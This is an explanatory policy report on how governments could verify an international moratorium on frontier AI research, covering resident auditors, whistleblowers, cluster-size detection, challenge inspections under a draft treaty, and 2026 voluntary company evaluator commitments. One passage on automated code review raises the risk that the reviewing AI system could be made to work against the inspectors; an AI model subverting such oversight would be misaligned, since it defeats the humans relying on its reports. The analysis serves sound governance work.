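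No outsider could impose an AI moratorium on the United States or China, but together they could impose one on smaller countries and keep their own laboratories, much as the occupiers did in 1946. To accept equal limits on themselves, they would need either a good chance of catching each other's secret projects or a shared belief that a secret project would endanger the country running it. Governments can use inspectors and intelligence to improve their chance of catching secret projects. A shared belief in the danger depends on evidence about AI itself, which a government may be slow to accept if it trusts its own scientists more than its rival's.

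## Checking private laboratories and concealed government projects

The same AI ban is much easier to check at a private company than at a government laboratory. An inspector who suspects a company of breaking the ban can usually count on help from its government, but when the government is the suspect, it controls the records, the police and access to the site.

The host government's willingness to co-operate affects how easily a laboratory can be checked more than who owns it does. A state can make its own laboratory easy to check by declaring it and letting inspectors in. A company that works secretly for its government may be as hard to check as an army base.

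### Three kinds of violator

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check a ban on AI research as well as a cap on training. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the 2025 draft agreement. He considers three kinds of violator:

- A state with excellent security might run a covert project, perhaps in data centres that nobody else knows about.
- A known organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might do forbidden research, although such organisations generally obey the law.
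- Academics and small groups with little money might carry on out of conviction. They would probably make slow progress unless they found a wholly new approach.

A declared government laboratory counts as a known organisation, although Scher's examples are companies. The same checks could work there if the government allowed them.

Research is harder to check than training because it can need little equipment. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is half the draft agreement's threshold for declaring a cluster. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters reliably. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips and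 becomes easier to notice.

The law would deter many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The guess is more plausible for companies, which need investors and staff who want to stay out of prison, than for secret state projects, which have government funding and scientists who would be following orders.

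### Checks that need the host's co-operation

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at declared organisations, five at the use of declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, national leaders could announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. This might make an official hesitate, although it would not prove that anyone was complying.

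Resident auditors would work full time inside a laboratory and report to the international body that sent them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who is there every day can learn what the staff are working on, which a two-day visitor cannot. A government can pass a law requiring companies to admit auditors. At a weapons laboratory, it would also have to give the auditors security clearances, and a treaty might require some of them to be foreigners.

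Automated code review could reduce the need for people to read secrets. An AI system would examine an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible breaches, such as a new training algorithm, to the inspectors. This could protect both a company's trade secrets and an army's classified work. But inspectors would need proof that every required review took place, and that the reviewing system was competent and had not been made to work against them. Scher considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations, but these methods still need development.

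Staff attestations are much simpler. Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that their organisation was doing no forbidden research and planned none. This is modelled on an American law that requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts and punishes false statements. Scher expects attestations to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would probably work better at companies than in government, because the state could prosecute an employee who lied for a company but would be less likely to prosecute an official who lied on a minister's orders.

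Inspectors could also check training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. Scher rates this highly because it can expose research done elsewhere. If a government laboratory's secret discovery later appeared in the code for a large run at a declared data centre, inspectors could ask where it came from. These checks would not reveal research that was never used on declared chips.

### Checks aimed at hidden projects

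Scher prioritises whistleblowers for detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects using their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent confidentiality agreements from stopping anyone reporting a breach. It would also require states to protect informants and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. Asylum matters most for government staff, because an engineer on a secret army project may have to leave the country before reporting it, while a company's engineer can report a secret training run to the authorities at home.

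Large AI projects have many potential informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The contributor lists leave out many others who could know about a breach, such as the builders of the data centres. The number of potential informants may fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

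Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without anyone's permission by studying satellite images, intercepting communications, tracking chip purchases and recruiting sources. The draft agreement would forbid states to interfere with this monitoring or hide sites from it. Scher still thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and the buildings that house them leave much physical trace.

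The draft also lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and the researcher's own government may watch in case of misconduct. An official's presence might reassure a company scientist, but a scientist from a secret government project would be much less likely to speak freely. Polygraphs are unlikely to solve this problem. The CIA requires them for its staff, but researchers have not established that they are reliable for screening.

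| Check | Whose help it needs | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | The laboratory and its government | What staff at the site do from day to day | Used at nuclear plants |
| Automated code review | The laboratory and its government | Whether the code it examines contains a forbidden method | Needs development |
| Staff attestations | The laboratory and its government | That named people have vouched for compliance | Easy to introduce |
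| Whistleblowers | An insider and a state that will protect them | That a project exists, and perhaps its purpose | Easy to introduce |
| Intelligence | None from the suspect | Signs of undeclared sites, purchases or staff | In use, with uncertain results |
| Short-notice inspection | Whoever controls the site | Whether undeclared chips are there | Needs an agreed procedure |

Nobody has tested these checks against an AI ban, because no such ban exists. Scher prioritised the checks by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. He warns that governments could misuse many of them to spy on researchers or suppress legitimate work. A state with weak courts might keep using a register of AI scientists in these ways long after the moratorium ended.

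Scher and colleagues rate some methods differently depending on whether a government is searching its own country or foreigners are checking that government. Police can pose as chip dealers to catch a private buyer, but doing so in another country would violate its sovereignty and would probably not expose a state project. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful for the domestic search but very useful for the international check, where inspectors have fewer other ways to learn what a government is hiding.

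### How size affects detection

The chance of finding a cluster depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| H100-equivalents | Can others find it? | When states should have such clusters under monitoring | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | Day 1 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | Day 1 | Just over a day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
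| 100 | Below this size, detection may become quite difficult | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Within two years | 2 years |

These are expert judgements rather than the results of a trial. The timetable is also looser than the 120 days in the agreement's text, because it allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

Large sites are detectable by their buildings, waste heat and power lines. A data centre with several hundred thousand chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors who enter a building can tell immediately whether it is a data centre.

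For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely more on domestic officials, who can search for a company's chips but are unlikely to expose those held by their own intelligence agency. To find a secret government cluster, other countries would depend on informants, inspections and sales records. Sales records may help even with classified programmes, because most chips pass through a manufacturer or dealer who keeps accounts. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so the records have large gaps.

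A private cluster of 1,000 chips may be fairly easy to find, while a government cluster of the same size may not be. A cluster of this size could reach the draft's main training limit in less than two weeks.

### Two reports on verification

Two longer reports, from November 2024 and July 2025, were fairly hopeful about checking even a state that wanted to deceive. Baker and colleagues wrote a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. It drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been through formal peer review. They considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and proposed six largely independent layers of checks:

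1. Security features inside the chips could record what they compute.
2. Devices attached to the network could read the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use.
4. Whistleblowers could report breaches.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence.

In principle, any one layer could check compliance if states built it fully, and several together would compensate for one another's failures. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, and concluded that states could eventually trust the results. But the first three layers need extensive research and testing before they could withstand a determined government. The three that depend on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

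In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed a worst case in which the violator is one of the world's most capable states, with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. They still thought that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if leaders had enough political will. Most of the methods they examined would take years to develop, but in the meantime inspectors could enter data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

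Physical inspection would be easier for companies to accept than for armies. A cloud provider might tolerate a foreign inspector beside its machines if the alternative was to switch them off. A defence ministry would object much more strongly, but it would have to accept more physical access until verification technology improves.

Scher and Thiergart expected companies to be easier to check than states, partly because companies are generally less capable of deception, more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers. For example, chips that can only run finished models might be enough to hold a company to a training ban but could not be relied on to restrain a powerful state.

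The reports and the draft agreement differ on how much to rely on searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart doubted that outsiders could reliably find a site with 5,000 chips, which would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, the draft agreement put that threshold at around 10,000. Baker and colleagues treated satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites as supplements to their six layers. All three works therefore also recommend tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that made the most advanced chips. A treaty should probably assume the more cautious threshold of 50,000, since overconfident inspectors would miss the government sites that rivals fear.

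Inspectors who find a violation may not know whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their territory. A government should normally notice a company's forbidden training run before foreigners do. If it reports the run promptly, it is probably not involved. Silence may mean that it is, but could also be due to incompetence, so other states would want more evidence before accusing the government of ordering the run.

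### Who can order an inspection under Article X

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. A party with credible information asks the Executive Council to approve one. If the council agrees, the state where the site is must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspectors. No party's territory can receive more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

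An inspection within 24 hours would be quick compared with those under the chemical weapons treaty, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could do most of a 10^24 FLOP run in that time, so inspectors would arrive too late to prevent it. They could still establish that the chips were there, and an undeclared cluster of that size would itself be a breach.

The larger difficulty is that the council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. If China had evidence of an undeclared cluster at an American air base and asked for an inspection, the United States could block it by voting against. China could protect its own bases in the same way. Either country could also shield an ally, or refuse a request from a third country such as India. Only states outside the council could have an inspection imposed on them, and only when both members agreed.

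Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, under which the accused state has no vote and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. But their voting rule does the reverse, giving the two states with the most advanced AI industries the best protection from inspection.

Their reasons concern the council as a whole. No agreement can work without the United States and China, so both must find it acceptable. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology develops, and other powerful states could join it later. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own verification programmes, using their intelligence services and everything the agreement's technical body learns. An American veto would keep Chinese inspectors out of the air base, but China could still monitor the base through its own programme.

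A refusal would also be risky. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but the measures can extend to cyber sabotage and military strikes. The council reviews them afterwards. China would therefore need American consent to visit the air base but not to attack the computers there. Fear of an attack might persuade the United States to allow the visit, but relying on that fear is dangerous between two countries with nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to make inspections easier to obtain.

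The accused state could instead lose its vote. In a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, so either country could inspect the other on demand. The annual limit of 20 inspections would be the main protection against harassment.

Scher suggests another possibility, an international judge whom the host country has agreed to appoint. The judge would decide whether the evidence justified a search, much as a domestic judge does before police enter a factory. That would be fairer than letting either rival decide, but the accuser might have to show the judge intelligence it wanted to keep secret.

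A third option is a fixed number of visits that neither side has to justify. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Because they were routine, asking for one was not an accusation. They covered only agreed kinds of site, so an AI treaty would have to extend them to suspected ones. The quota also did not guarantee access, since inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. A quota still looks like the most workable option for two rivals that will not trust a common judge, because each side gives up the same amount of secrecy and knows the limit in advance.

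### Evaluators and auditors in 2026

Some AI companies have agreed to outside checks without a treaty. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

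These arrangements resemble Scher's resident auditors but would give another country much less assurance. An international body would send Scher's auditors to check compliance with a ban. The American companies are admitting evaluators and auditors voluntarily, and there is no ban to enforce. China has no right to their findings and would have reason to doubt auditors hired by an American company.

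Voluntary checks could still be useful practice. Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary company commitments and pilot programmes because so many checks are untried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot used chips with security features intended to let an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. If evaluators can work inside a company for a year without leaking its methods, a government will find it harder to argue that outside inspection is impossible.

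### Is there an equivalent for government laboratories?

Neither the evaluators nor the accord covers training that a government does itself, even if it starts from a company's finished model. As far as is known, the US Energy Department, the Pentagon and the Chinese government have not promised to admit outside evaluators to their own AI training.

Weapons laboratories can operate with outside inspectors on site. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an agency independent of the Energy Department, and the board has stationed inspectors at Los Alamos. They have clearances, watch the work and write regular reports, many of them public. The board oversees nuclear safety and can make recommendations, but it cannot order the laboratory to stop. Congress could create a similar body for AI, give it the power to halt a training run, and station its staff at every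 federal laboratory with a large enough computing cluster.

That would help American legislators find out whether their own agencies obeyed a ban, but it would do little to convince China, which would see one part of the American government vouching for another. Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to an international equivalent. It would let the United States and China place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including projects that are hard to tell apart from banned research. The wording is not limited to companies, so a Chinese auditor could in principle work at Los Alamos and an American one at a Chinese military institute.

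Both governments would probably resist that more than any other part of the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that a host may find it easier to trust inspectors from a third party, who have less reason to steal its secrets. However, a third party would take longer to organise and would lack a great power's intelligence-gathering. They also mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The same approach could work for resident auditors. A weapons laboratory that would not accept a rival's official might accept a Swiss or Singaporean auditor with a narrow brief, who could alert both governments if the chips there began a forbidden run.
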